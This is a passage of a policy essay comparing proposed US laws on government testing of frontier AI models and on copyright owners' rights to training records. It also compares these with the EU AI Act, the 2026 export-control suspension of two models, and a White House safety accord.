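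The Secretary can propose a different definition of the systems covered, which could raise or lower the computing threshold, but the change would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This is an improvement on the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold can't go down, although a Congress that has struggled to pass any AI safety bill would have to approve each change.

In March 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, put almost the same text into Title VI of a much larger draft, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (the capitals are an acronym of its full title). Title VI has the same examiner, list of materials, ban on deployment and fines, and it also attaches no consequence to a bad result.

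Another title of the draft would establish CAISI by statute within the Commerce Department to work on voluntary standards, so Commerce would develop measurement methods while the Energy Department ran the compulsory tests. A third title would require yearly private audits of high-risk AI systems for political bias. The draft also includes the TRAIN Act's subpoena for copyright owners, but does not connect it to the safety tests. Even if the Energy Department already held Halden's training data, the novelist would still have to subpoena Halden for the records.

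### Warner's two bills

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed two versions of compulsory government access. The later version, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, would have created an AI Safety Board and a 45-day access period. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

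One objection is weak evidence of how the bill would have done in a vote. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Cruz wants federal AI rules, but mainly to prevent what he calls a chaotic patchwork of state laws. He also chairs the committee to which the Senate referred the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and will lose that post when Democrats take over in January. On the day of Cruz's objection, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that wider talks were also going badly and that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the election.

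Warner's earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), was part of a package he announced on 21 July. It would require a company to give the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified networks, access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it. This would include the weights and all the software needed to run them. The bill would not require access to training data or internal company records, so the NSA could learn what Halden's model can do but not whether Halden had hidden a worrying test result.

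The July bill has no computing threshold. It covers any model that performs at a high level, or could be modified to, on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would develop tests to work out which capabilities qualify. Small, efficient models would not escape coverage by falling below a threshold, but a company would not know for sure whether its model was covered until it was tested. The bill would let companies contest having to list a model on a public register, which may settle some disputes over coverage.

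The board shows how a public examiner could use secret information. Its members would come from several agencies and from outside government, including AI companies. They would need top secret clearances, and the Director of National Intelligence would have to give them access to relevant information on cyber threats. Members with a financial interest in a decision could not take part in it.

The bill would also let operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, test a model's effect on their own systems before the model's release. The water utility in the Halden example could find out whether the model could reach its pumps, and might have a few weeks to fix the vulnerability. No other bill discussed so far would give the likely victims of an attack this chance.

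A company that released a model without giving the NSA access would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. If it did not, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. After the tests, however, the NSA could offer only "voluntary security guidance", so Halden could carry on despite a damning result, as it could under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Title VI | Warner's July bill |
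|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Models with seriously dangerous capabilities |
| Who tests | Department of Energy | NSA |
| What the developer hands over | On request: code, weights, training data, details of design and training | The model, including its weights and the software to run it |
| When | From the start of training; no deadline for finishing the tests | At least 21 days before release |
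| If the developer refuses | No deployment; at least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day, after seven days to comply |
| If the model does badly | A report and recommendations | Voluntary guidance |

Both of these bills let officials examine a model closely but give them no new power to stop it, which weakens one of the best arguments for public examiners, that the government can act on what it finds. The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors but gives the Secretary of Commerce that power in an emergency. Congress could easily add the same emergency power to either of the other two bills.

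### What the government already does

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, including those it signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The 2024 agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, but no power to punish a developer that declines testing or to block a model it has concerns about.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explains that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Within days of the signing, though, the administration showed it could restrict a model by other means.

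On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. It cited an undisclosed security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models worldwide within hours.

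This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, published by Sen. Mark Warner's office in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The department and Anthropic negotiated for 18 days. A set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted all the controls on 30 June. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after discussions with the administration.

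### A licence without a statute

Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. No law requires Halden to get permission before releasing a model, and it could decline to join the voluntary framework. But Halden has seen the government switch off a competitor's best products in an afternoon, so it would be reckless to release a powerful model without first finding out whether officials objected. If they did, Halden would probably wait. The framework would then work much like a licensing system, but without the published standards, deadlines and appeals that usually come with one.

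Lori Trahan put the argument more bluntly in June, saying of the administration's decisions about who could use new models, "No law. No process. No oversight" (Tech Policy Press, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). "No law" is an overstatement, because the Commerce Department was using export-control powers that Congress had given it. But Congress had not passed any law on licensing AI models, and the senators complained that the department had kept them poorly informed about how it was using its existing powers.

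Two restrictions in one month are weak evidence of a pattern, and the administration may have had good reasons that it could not publish. But as of early November it was still refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026). Developers can't comply with a standard they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government treats rival companies alike.

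The senators also warn that customers will turn to Chinese models if American ones might disappear without warning. They note that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. The rise is weak evidence that customers switched, since investors may only have expected them to. Still, a business that had built its customer service around Fable 5 would have had good reason to look for a second supplier.

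Both sides of the audit debate can use this episode. Opponents can say that any government access will turn into control over releases. Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) made this prediction about the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, calling its duty to supply information, backed by fines, a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become an active one. Supporters can reply that the government already controls some releases, and that a statute would at least make it follow rules. The senators want the administration to specify what notice a company gets, how it can offer technical evidence, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. A good audit law would specify all of these, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill specifies hardly any.

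### Staff and politics

To be a competent examiner, the government needs up-to-date testing methods and people who know how to use them, in addition to classified intelligence and supercomputers. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that most of those methods and people are in the companies. Sharing intelligence with the testers would require clearances and arrangements between agencies that do not yet exist in usable form. The institute suspects that sharing the intelligence may prove harder than gathering it.

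The number of tests is at least manageable. If five developers each released four major models a year, the government would have 20 to examine. At 21 days each, that makes 420 days of testing, which two teams could just about handle. At 45 days each, it makes 900 days, which would take three teams. Each team would need specialists in biology, hacking and AI, whom the companies can pay far more than the government usually does. The calculation leaves out updates between major releases, which can change what a model can do.

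Congress could pay for this, but the bills mostly don't. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News. Warner's July bill tells the NSA to draw on resources provided under a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have done more. Besides funding CAISI, it would have let the center hire "critical technical experts" at higher pay, according to ArcaMax. A weak examiner may be worse than none if the public takes its tests as a guarantee. A compulsory test with no deadline could also delay a safe model for months if the testers were busy.

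The government would also need experts to oversee licensed auditors. But checking an auditor's plan takes fewer people than testing every model, so this objection is stronger against public examiners.

Political pressure is harder to fix with money. The President controls the Energy and Commerce departments and the NSA, and could press examiners to find fault with a chatbot whose political slant he disliked. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's vague references to civil liberties and labour markets would make such a finding easier to justify, and its classified tests would make it harder to challenge.

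Pressure could also work the other way. In September President Trump publicly called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). An examiner who works for him might hesitate to report signs of a takeover. Private auditors would be less exposed to this pressure, although under the FRONTIER Act a Commerce Department official could still revoke their licences.

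Supporters could answer much of this objection by changing the bills. Congress could require the examiner to publish its criteria, apply the same core tests to every developer and give written reasons for any restriction, with a secret annex if necessary. It could also give developers a quick appeal to a court. These changes would not stop a determined President from misusing the system, but they would leave a record for a judge to examine.

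### The European Union's version

The European Union has already written many of these protections into law. Its AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission exercises those powers through its AI Office. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

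Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to hand over the technical documents that the Act makes it keep, and any other information needed to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through a programming interface, which lets its testers' software send the model inputs and collect the outputs, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That phrase probably covers the model's weights, but a developer might dispute this because the article doesn't mention them.

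The European Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation, so a private specialist can do the testing while working for the government instead of the developer. This would remove the client relationship between examiner and developer without requiring the government to employ every expert it needs, and American lawmakers could copy it fairly easily.

When the Commission requests access, it must give its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Both the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and Warner's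 July bill leave out these powers to act on a bad result.

Halden would still not need a licence from the Commission before releasing a model in Europe, and the AI Office would not automatically test every new model. An evaluation might therefore come only after millions of people had started using a dangerous one. Warner's approach would let the examiner evaluate a model before release, when a fix could still prevent the harm.

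The European power also covers copyright to a limited extent. Developers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, and the Commission can demand information to check that they have done both. But the Act's preamble rules out checking the training data work by work. The AI Office could tell Halden that its summary was inadequate, but it would not check whether the novelist's book was in the training data.

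The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to see how well they work. Its main proposal for amending the Act, published in November 2025, was mostly about delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems. It would also have put the AI Office in charge of more AI products, including many that developers build on their own general-purpose models, and so given its examiners more work.

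## The case for letting copyright owners demand training records

None of the safety bills would require anyone to tell the novelist whether Halden copied her book. Copyright owners want her to have a legal right to demand that information from Halden. Copyright gives her the exclusive right to copy her novel, but she can enforce it only against copying she knows about. A rival publisher's pirate edition would turn up in shops, but a pirated file used to train a model stays on Halden's servers, and the model may never produce a sentence she would recognise. In that case, only Halden would know about the copying, and it would have no reason to tell her.

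A copyright owner would have to sue to use discovery, before knowing whether she had a case. A large publisher can afford that risk but most novelists can't, so secrecy protects developers best against the owners with the least money. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, also argues in Publishers Weekly's *Senate Bill Tries Again to Make AI Training Transparent* (2025) that authors "have a right to know when their works have been copied".

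The main bill on the subject is the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced it as S. 2455 in July 2025 with Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Adam Schiff. The House version, H.R. 7209, is substantively the same. Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in January 2026, and one more member of each party had joined them by July, according to PolicyRisk.

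Most of the creative industries support the bill. *Welch and Blackburn Host 20+ Music Artists on Capitol Hill* (Office of Sen. Peter Welch, 2026) lists endorsers including Universal Music, Warner Music, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Association of American Publishers and several societies that collect royalties for songwriters. Supporters' reasons differ. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) says the bill would give owners "meaningful access to the courts" (Office of Rep. Madeleine Dean, *Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training*). The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences to copy published works, hopes it would let owners get information without going to court.

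Both could be right, since proof that Halden used a catalogue is as useful in a negotiation as in a trial. Chen, a law student writing for a Berkeley technology law journal, expects the bill to strengthen owners' bargaining position and encourage standard licences covering many works at once. An association of scientific publishers offers a weaker reason, that scientific knowledge needs a traceable history. The bill would do little for a scientist trying to trace a chatbot's claim, because only copyright owners could ask for records, and only about their own works.

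### What the bill would let an owner do

The TRAIN Act would add a section 514 to the Copyright Act. Only the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right under copyright, or someone the owner has authorised, could request training records. A beneficial owner is typically an author who has transferred the copyright to a publisher in return for royalties, so the novelist would qualify whether or not she had transferred hers. She could also authorise her agent or the Authors Guild to file for her. She would not need to register her copyright first, although American authors normally must do so before they can sue. Because copyright arises automatically when someone writes down something original, nearly everyone who has kept a blog could also qualify.

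The request must go to the "developer" of a generative AI model. Under the bill, a developer makes, owns or substantially modifies a model, and also curates the training data, uses it for training or supervises that work. State and local agencies count, but noncommercial end users don't. The definition mentions outside curators of training data, but covers them only if they also make, own or substantially modify a model. An organisation that only gathered books and passed them to Halden would therefore seem not to be covered, which is probably not what the drafters intended.

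The owner files a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration with the clerk of any federal district court. The declaration must contain three statements:

- she has a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer used at least part of one of her works to train the model;
- she wants the records in order to find out whether it did;
- she will use them only to protect her rights.

The first statement is easy to make because it requires only a "subjective" belief. The copyright owner must hold that belief honestly, but it doesn't have to be reasonable, and she needn't attach any evidence. If the papers are in order, the clerk must issue the subpoena without showing it to a judge.

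The developer must then disclose to the copyright owner copies of her works, or records "sufficient to identify with certainty" which of them it used. It must do so "expeditiously", but the bill sets no number of days. She can't ask about anyone else's works, and she must keep what she receives confidential. If she asks in bad faith, the developer can seek sanctions under the federal rule against abusive court filings, but it would usually have to prove that she didn't believe her own declaration, which is hard to do.

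### One novelist's request

Suppose the novelist has written six books. She notices that Halden's chatbot can name a minor character from one that has been out of print for years. The name could have come from a review, but the chatbot's answer is enough for an honest belief that Halden trained it on her work. She lists her six titles, signs the declaration, gets the subpoena from the clerk and delivers it to Halden.

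Halden easily finds four of her books by searching the file list for its 200,000 books. But the bill also covers "any portion" of a work, so Halden would have to search the web pages in its crawl for chapters that somebody had posted. It would need her text to do that, and although the bill doesn't require her to supply it, a sensible owner would.

Halden could reply with four lines from its file list. These would identify the books with certainty but not show whether they came from a shop or a pirate site. The bill gives her no separate right to know the source, but it requires developers to hand over the copies or records "requested by the subpoena", which suggests she can choose between them. She would do better to ask for copies, because a pirated file sometimes carries the name of the site that distributed it.

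She would learn nothing about books that Halden had downloaded but never used for training. If Halden downloaded a million novels from a pirate site and trained on 200,000 of them, the owners of the other 800,000 would have no right to its records, even though downloading a book also makes a copy.

The confidentiality clause would also stop her from showing the records to "any other person" without "proper authorization or consent", and the bill doesn't say who can authorise her. Read literally, the ban covers even her lawyer. A court would surely let her use the records in a lawsuit, perhaps under seal. But she could not freely compare results with other novelists, which is how authors with small claims would usually organise a joint case.

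This assumes Halden cooperates. The bill borrows the federal rules for document subpoenas, which let a recipient object, or ask a judge to cancel or narrow a subpoena that imposes an undue burden or exposes trade secrets. If Halden objects, the novelist must ask a judge to order disclosure, and she will probably need a lawyer after all. The procedure might still cost less than a full infringement case, but a developer with a large legal department could make it expensive.

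### What happens if the developer refuses

If a developer fails to comply, a court must presume that it "made copies of the copyrighted work". Halden could rebut the presumption with evidence that it never had the book.

The presumption covers only copying, which is one part of an infringement case. The novelist would still have to show that she owned a valid copyright, and Halden could still plead fair use.

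Halden might therefore prefer to refuse. Suppose its files would show that the novel came from a pirate site, which could damage its fair use defence. If Halden refused, the court would presume that it had copied the book, which it might have been willing to admit anyway, but Halden would keep the source secret. The bill also adopts the ordinary remedies for disobeying a subpoena, so a judge could order Halden to comply and hold it in contempt if it still refused, but the novelist would have to go to court to get that order. Congress could make refusal less attractive by having courts also presume that a developer that refuses got its copy unlawfully, unless the developer proves otherwise.

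The bill gives the novelist no right to run tests on the model or to inspect its weights. She can question the chatbot like any other customer, but she can't make Halden switch off a filter that stops it from reciting books. This limit matters little to most owners if the developer has a list of training files to disclose, but it matters more when the records are missing.

### Mass requests, small developers and missing records

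Because the bill lets nearly anyone send a subpoena, it could produce a great many. If 100,000 owners each sent Halden one request, and each request took an hour of staff time, Halden would need about 50 people for a year to answer them. Chen also doubts that the sanctions for bad faith would prevent strategic misuse. A rival could not use the bill to obtain Halden's whole file list, but an owner with a large catalogue could use repeated requests to pressure Halden during a licensing negotiation.

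Supporters reply that a developer has to disclose only the works of the owner who asks, and that owners must swear to their belief and purpose. The limit on disclosure is a good answer to the fear that competitors would see everything. But neither rule does much to limit the number of requests, since 100,000 authors could all swear truthfully. Automation would help more, because Halden could build a tool that compared a list of titles with its file list in seconds, and most requests would then take little work. Because agents can file for owners, a society with thousands of members might also be able to combine their requests, though the bill should make that clearer.

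A small developer would find this harder. The bill has no revenue or computing threshold, so it would cover a university laboratory or a five-person company that fine-tuned somebody else's model. The small company would have to account only for works it had used itself, which might be a few thousand documents. But it would have no staff to spare for subpoenas, and a single court dispute could cost more than its model had earned. Congress could exempt the smallest developers or let them charge a fee for searching, although a total exemption might encourage large companies to get their data through small ones.

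Missing records are a more serious problem. The TRAIN Act requires developers to disclose copies or records of their training data, but not to create them or keep them for any length of time. Chen wrongly describes the bill as requiring developers to set up and maintain a complete, traceable record of that data. If Halden deleted its book files after training and never kept a list, it could tell the novelist that it had nothing to send.

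The novelist could argue that Halden had failed to comply because it had not produced records that identified her works with certainty, and that the court should presume copying. Halden would answer that it can't disclose records that don't exist. The bill doesn't settle this dispute. If missing records led to a presumption of copying, developers would keep careful logs. Otherwise, their safest policy would be to keep as few records as possible, at least until a lawsuit seemed likely and the ordinary duty to preserve evidence applied. Supporters could fix this by adding a sentence that requires developers to keep a list of training sources for several years after a model's release.

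### The piracy subpoena it copies

The sponsors modelled the TRAIN Act on section 512(h) of the Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to help owners identify people who post pirated material online. Under both, a court clerk issues a subpoena without a judge's approval. As Chief Judge Ginsburg (2003) explained in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Verizon Internet Services, Inc.*, an owner using section 512(h) must file a notice identifying the work and the infringing material, a proposed subpoena, and a sworn declaration that the owner wants the infringer's identity to protect a copyright.

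The RIAA used these subpoenas in 2003 to get the names of people sharing music. Some internet providers complied, and the RIAA sent letters to several hundred of their customers or sued them. Verizon refused, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in its favor. A subpoena requires a notice identifying material that the provider can remove or block. Verizon only carried data between its customers' computers and had no pirated songs on its own servers to remove, so the court held that the RIAA could not give it a valid notice.

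Other courts agreed. Judge Bye (2005), in *In re Charter Communications, Inc., Subpoena Enforcement Matter*, rejected subpoenas to identify about 200 customers of a cable company. Judge Christen (2025), in *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers*, upheld a decision to cancel a film company's subpoena to identify 29 customers of another cable company. Copyright owners can still use Section 512(h) against companies that store material for their users. But in a review of the 1998 law, the Copyright Office found that they seldom do, partly because courts read the section restrictively and partly because the information "is often of little use". TorrentFreak's *US Copyright Office’s Proposed DMCA Fine-Tuning Could Be Bad News for Pirates* notes that the subpoenas are nevertheless cheap and quick.

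This record should ease fears of a flood of requests only a little. The courts blocked the use of section 512(h) that owners wanted most, and proof that a rich company copied a novel is worth more than the name behind an internet account. The TRAIN Act would also be easier to use, because the novelist would need only a suspicion, whereas an owner using section 512(h) must already have found the infringing material. And it would make a suspected infringer hand over evidence about its own conduct, while section 512(h) requires an internet provider to give information about somebody else's.

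The legal defect that defeated the RIAA would not affect the TRAIN Act, because the Act's subpoena doesn't depend on a notice to remove anything. But the courts raised other doubts that might affect it. In the cable case, Bye suggested without deciding that Congress may not be able to make a court clerk issue subpoenas when no lawsuit exists. The case also shows the risk of requiring disclosure before an appeal is decided. The courts refused to pause the order, so the cable company handed over its customers' details in November 2003. By the time it won, in January 2005, the RIAA had been free to use them for more than a year. An appeals court can order a copyright owner to return a developer's records, but the owner would still know what they contained.

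Section 512(h) also became outdated, because Congress wrote it before people began swapping music directly between their computers and judges declined to extend it to cover that. The TRAIN Act could become outdated in the same way, because it covers only works that a developer used "to train" a model. A chatbot can also look up passages in a stored library while it answers a question. If Halden kept the novel in such a library but never trained on it, the bill would not entitle the novelist to any records.

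### Telling everyone before release

The *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, would require developers to disclose their training sources without being asked. Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, introduced it as S. 3813 in February 2026. A developer would have to send the Copyright Office a "sufficiently detailed summary of each copyrighted work" in its training data, and a link to the dataset if it was public. The notice would be due at least 30 days before the developer released the model or used it commercially, even internally. The office would put every notice in a public database.

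The novelist could search the database in a minute, without a subpoena or a sworn declaration. The bill covers only works registered with the Copyright Office and certain old sound recordings, so it would cover her book only if her publisher had registered it. Because of this limit, developers wouldn't have to list billions of ordinary web pages, but they would still have to work out which of those pages contained registered works. That could be a large job if the office's records didn't match the way the files were labelled.

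The novelist could sue if Halden left her book out. A court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000 for each failure, payable to the Copyright Office, and could award her legal fees. It could also order Halden to stop using her work to train or release a model until the company filed the notice. The penalties alone would matter little to a large company, because the bill caps them at $2.5 million a year. A company with $5 billion in revenue over three years earns that much in about 13 hours. The order could matter more, because removing one book from a finished model is hard, but Halden could end it by filing the missing notice.

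She would still have to know that Halden had left her out. If her title isn't in the database, either Halden never used the book or it broke the law, and she can't tell which from the database. A TRAIN Act subpoena would help her find out. The two bills would work better together, and Schiff sponsors both.

Schiff had introduced an earlier version in the House, the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024*. It covered all copyrighted works, registered or not, but only for AI systems offered to consumers. It had the same $5,000 minimum penalty with no annual cap, and it gave owners no right to sue. The newer bill covers fewer works but more models and lets owners enforce it themselves, which is a good trade for the novelist with a registered book.

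The European Union asks for less detail. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for the training-content summary that the AI Act requires. In the summary, companies name large public datasets and, for material taken from the web, list the top 10 percent of internet domains by amount of content. Small companies can list fewer. If Halden's books came from a well-known public dataset, the summary might name it and the novelist could check whether it included her book, but if they came from a private collection, she might see only a general description.

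| | TRAIN Act | CLEAR Act | EU summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the information | The owner who asks | Anyone | Anyone |
| What it covers | That owner's works | Each registered work | Main sources of training data |
| When | On request | 30 days before release or commercial use | By the time the model goes on sale in the EU |
| If the developer fails | Presumption of copying; possible contempt | Penalties up to $2.5 million a year; court order; legal fees | Fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

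The EU summary takes a developer much less effort to prepare than a list of works, and it reveals less to competitors. It would help a newspaper with a large website learn that a developer had probably copied its articles, but it would be much less useful to a novelist with no website of her own.

### Blackburn's draft

The TRAIN Act and the CLEAR Act would both leave judges to decide whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, the draft that contains the Energy Department's testing programme, includes the TRAIN Act's subpoena but also states that copying works without permission to train AI "shall not constitute fair use".

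Together, the two provisions would make refusing a subpoena much riskier. If Halden refused, the court would presume that it had copied the novel, and Halden could no longer plead fair use, so the novelist would be close to winning by the start of the trial.

The draft also covers distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The novelist's book might influence the second model even if that model's developer never had a copy. The draft would treat such a model as containing copyrighted material unless its developer proved, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it had used only authorised material or that the model neither contained nor could reproduce protected expression. A developer could hardly prove that it had used only authorised material without detailed records of its sources, so the draft would in effect make many companies keep the logs that the TRAIN Act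 does not require.

Another provision covers works with a machine-readable label recording their origin. A company that knowingly used a labelled work commercially to train AI would need the owner's express consent and would have to follow the owner's terms, including any on payment. The owner could sue for damages but would first have to discover the use, and a TRAIN Act subpoena would be the obvious way.

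The change to fair use would create its own problems. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, warns in S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026) that it "might grandfather in the existing models" and lock in an oligopoly. New developers would have to buy licences or train on works whose copyright had expired, while today's leaders kept the models they had built. Lemley adds that even those leaders would find their models hard to improve.

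It would also conflict with White House policy. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the administration's legislative framework of March 2026 asked Congress not to influence how courts decide fair use. In September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI's defence in a copyright case. The TRAIN Act on its own fits the framework better, because it would help owners discover the facts without changing the law on fair use. Chen still thinks President Trump might veto it as a burden on AI companies.

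### Royalty audits

American copyright law already gives some owners a right to audit, and the music industry uses it regularly. Under the Music Modernization Act of 2018, a streaming service can get a single licence covering nearly every song. The service pays royalties to the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which passes them on to songwriters and music publishers. The collective may audit each service once every three years, using an independent accountant experienced in music royalties. The collective pays for the audit unless the accountant finds that the service underpaid by 10 percent or more, in which case the service pays.

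These audits are much easier to carry out than a search through training data. The service has already agreed that it uses the songs and owes money for them, so nobody is searching a likely opponent's files for evidence of wrongdoing. The service must report each month what it played and keep records of use, which the accountant can check. The accountant then uses a royalty formula to calculate how much the service owes. An error usually leads to another payment, without a court having to decide whether the service was allowed to play the song.

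The arrangement also prevents mass requests. A songwriter who doubts her payments can audit the collective once a year, alone or with others. She can't send her own accountant to audit each streaming service, so the services deal with one auditor instead of thousands of songwriters.

Congress could borrow parts of this for AI without first settling the argument over fair use. It could require developers to keep a list of the works they train on, and let one neutral body compare that list with owners' catalogues. The novelist would send her six titles to that body, and Halden would open its records to one auditor every year or two. The rest would be harder to copy, because a royalty audit depends on a licence that sets a price for each use, and Halden has no such licence for most of its books. The auditor could tell the novelist that Halden had used four of her books, but not whether it owed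 her anything or how much.

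## The case against a mandatory right: voluntary audits, published reports and lawsuits

Opponents of a mandatory audit right can point out that the largest developers have agreed to hire auditors, that many developers publish reports on their models, and that courts can order developers to open their files. They add that nobody yet knows how to audit these models well, and that forcing developers to let outsiders in would spread secrets and burden small companies most. President Trump, who could veto any bill, makes some of these arguments.

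### Why a legal duty might backfire

In September 2026, Trump told reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Desai, who runs a firm that assesses AI and wants more outside assessment, partly agrees. She writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the industry still needs clearer expectations about assessors' qualifications and methods.

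If Congress made audits compulsory before the industry had settled those expectations, Halden might buy a certificate that nobody knew how to interpret. The water utility might rely on that certificate and put off repairs to its own network, which would leave the utility worse off than it would be without an audit.

This argument supports delaying the FRONTIER Act's judgments of adequacy, but it is a weak argument against the Act's compliance audits. Judging whether Halden's model could help someone make a weapon requires methods that are still immature. Checking whether Halden asked the 50 questions it promised to ask, or whether a novel appears in its file list, is closer to ordinary bookkeeping.

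Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations a House task force on AI made in December 2024. A statute could also go out of date in under two years. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to avoid this by leaving the choice of tests to auditors, but the Act's computing threshold could still become outdated.

The trade group NetChoice raised a common industry objection, that the audits in the June draft could endanger companies' secrets. Suppose Halden keeps its weights on servers guarded by a single security team. If three auditors each take a copy, a thief has four places to try, and the weights are only as safe as the worst-guarded copy. Auditing on Halden's premises would avoid the extra copies, but an auditor could still remember how Halden filters its data and use that knowledge to help the next client.

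Mandatory audits would also cost small companies a larger share of their revenue. A $3 million audit, for example, would take 6 percent of annual revenue from a company that earns $50 million, but 0.06 percent from one that earns $5 billion. Desai also warns that assessments too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps in the market. This objection has little force against the FRONTIER Act, which requires audits only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, but it is much stronger against the TRAIN Act, which has no size threshold.

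Voluntary arrangements can favour large companies too. Nolan (2026) reported in August that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy of the government's voluntary testing framework, and that critics feared the government was quietly deciding which companies got a head start. With a published legal duty, small companies would at least know what they had to do.

### The administration, Cruz and a divided industry

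The administration mainly worries that regulation will slow American companies down. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the President's efforts to remove "onerous regulations" and protect companies from the cost of complying with many different state laws. His legislative framework of March 2026 favours innovation without new regulatory bodies, according to a machine-generated summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary and Warner's new board would both be hard to reconcile with that framework.

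Trump has hesitated even over voluntary testing. He signed the June order on pre-release testing less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony because he feared a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

Ted Cruz, who blocked Warner's bill in September, would go further and loosen some existing rules. His SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for temporary exemptions from federal regulations that hindered a product. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they planned to limit them. Cruz reasons that companies need room to experiment, and that regulators can learn from the results before they write permanent rules. That approach works reasonably well when a product's failures are small and visible, but it is less suited to catastrophic risks, because one failed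 experiment could cause the disaster the rules were meant to prevent.

AI companies are divided over compulsory examination. OpenAI supports compulsory outside audits, as described above, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies that already pay for extensive testing may have commercial reasons to want their competitors to do the same. Still, the two companies' support counts against the argument that compulsory examination would cripple American AI, because they are among those with the most to lose if it did.

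### The White House accord

The best evidence for the voluntary approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

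1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
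4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

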